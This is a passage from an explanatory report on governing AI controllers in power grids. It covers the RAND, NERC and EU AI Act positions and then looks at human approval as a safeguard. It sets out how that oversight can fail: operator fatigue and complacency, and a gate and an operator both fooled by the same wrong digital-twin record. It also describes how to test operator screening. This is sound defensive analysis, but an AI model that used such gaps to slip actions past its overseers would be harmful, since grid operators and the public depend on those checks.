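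van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, a RAND report, recommend that energy companies tell the regulator about planned AI applications proactively and in good faith. This would give a regulator time to ask for evidence before a controller is in use, whereas New York's inventory will mostly list systems already in place. The RAND team also recommends that companies have access to experts who can weigh the risks against the benefits. Without such expertise, a utility would have to rely on the vendor's reading of its own tests.

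NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. Unlike a reliability standard, a white paper isn't binding. But the existing standards apply to a utility whether a person or a learned controller chose the action, so a developer can't excuse a violation because no standard mentions AI.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further, classing AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. For systems that keep learning in use, it also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem that resembles feedback-induced shift. The Act does not set a violation rate, so a reviewer would have to decide what "appropriate"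 means for a reactor controller. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators have postponed them for this category to December 2027.

People may disagree about which grid controllers the category includes. According to the 2024 text, safety components protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function. A shield that blocks dangerous switching seems to fit. A controller that dispatches generators to save money fits less well, although its mistakes could do more harm.

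### Human approval as a safeguard

Many utilities treat human approval as the main protection. CAISO keeps final decisions with its operators, and ERCOT describes learned tools for real-time operation as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations. Human approval helps because an operator may know about a storm, a strike or a repair crew missing from the controller's data, and can reject a proposal that makes no sense.

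Approval takes time, though. A controller that proposes an action every five minutes makes 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If each takes three minutes to check, the operator spends 60% of the shift on approvals. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and growing cognitive load on operators among the problems that AI might ease. Having to approve every action could make both worse. Time was also part of the reason Swissgrid's operators hardly used the tool that became its autopilot. An emergency like the Iberian blackout leaves almost no time for approval.

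Operators may also come to rely on a controller that is nearly always right. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator with 96 proposals per shift receives a dangerous one about every ten shifts. Suppose operators catch 90% of these at first, but only 50% after months of good proposals. Five times as many dangerous actions would then reach the grid, although the controller has not changed. A high approval rate would not reveal this, because a careful operator would also approve 999 proposals out of 1,000.

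Careful operators can still approve a dangerous action if their information is wrong. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) considers requests from AI agents to change how much power solar plants and batteries may send into a distribution feeder. The feeder's voltage has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. An ordinary software gate approves a request if

$$\text{the measurements pass a consistency check}\quad\text{and}\quad\max_j\hat v_j^{+}\le 1.05-\delta$$

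where $\hat v_j^{+}$ is the predicted voltage at point $j$ after the change, and $\delta$ is now a safety margin. The prediction comes from a digital twin, a model of the feeder built from the utility's records.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.005 and the twin predicts a highest voltage of 1.043, so the gate approves the request. But the records list a solar plant on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, and the true voltage will be 1.058. An operator who checks the request on a screen fed by the same twin also sees 1.043 and approves it. Both approvals rely on the same wrong record. A voltage meter outside the twin's usual data sources, or a technician's check of the connection, could reveal the error.

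A reviewer can test how well operators screen a controller's proposals by mixing dangerous proposals with ordinary ones in a training simulator. If operators reject 18 of 20 dangerous proposals, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is still 28%. They may also do better in a drill than on a normal night because they expect trouble. The test should therefore run for whole shifts, include other alarms and measure how long each decision takes.

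Human approval is most useful when operators have time and independent information. If a maintenance outage is planned for next week, an engineer can run an independent study and postpone the work if the result is unclear. But when a reactor has to connect within ten seconds, the utility has to decide beforehand, while setting the controller's limits and testing its fallback.
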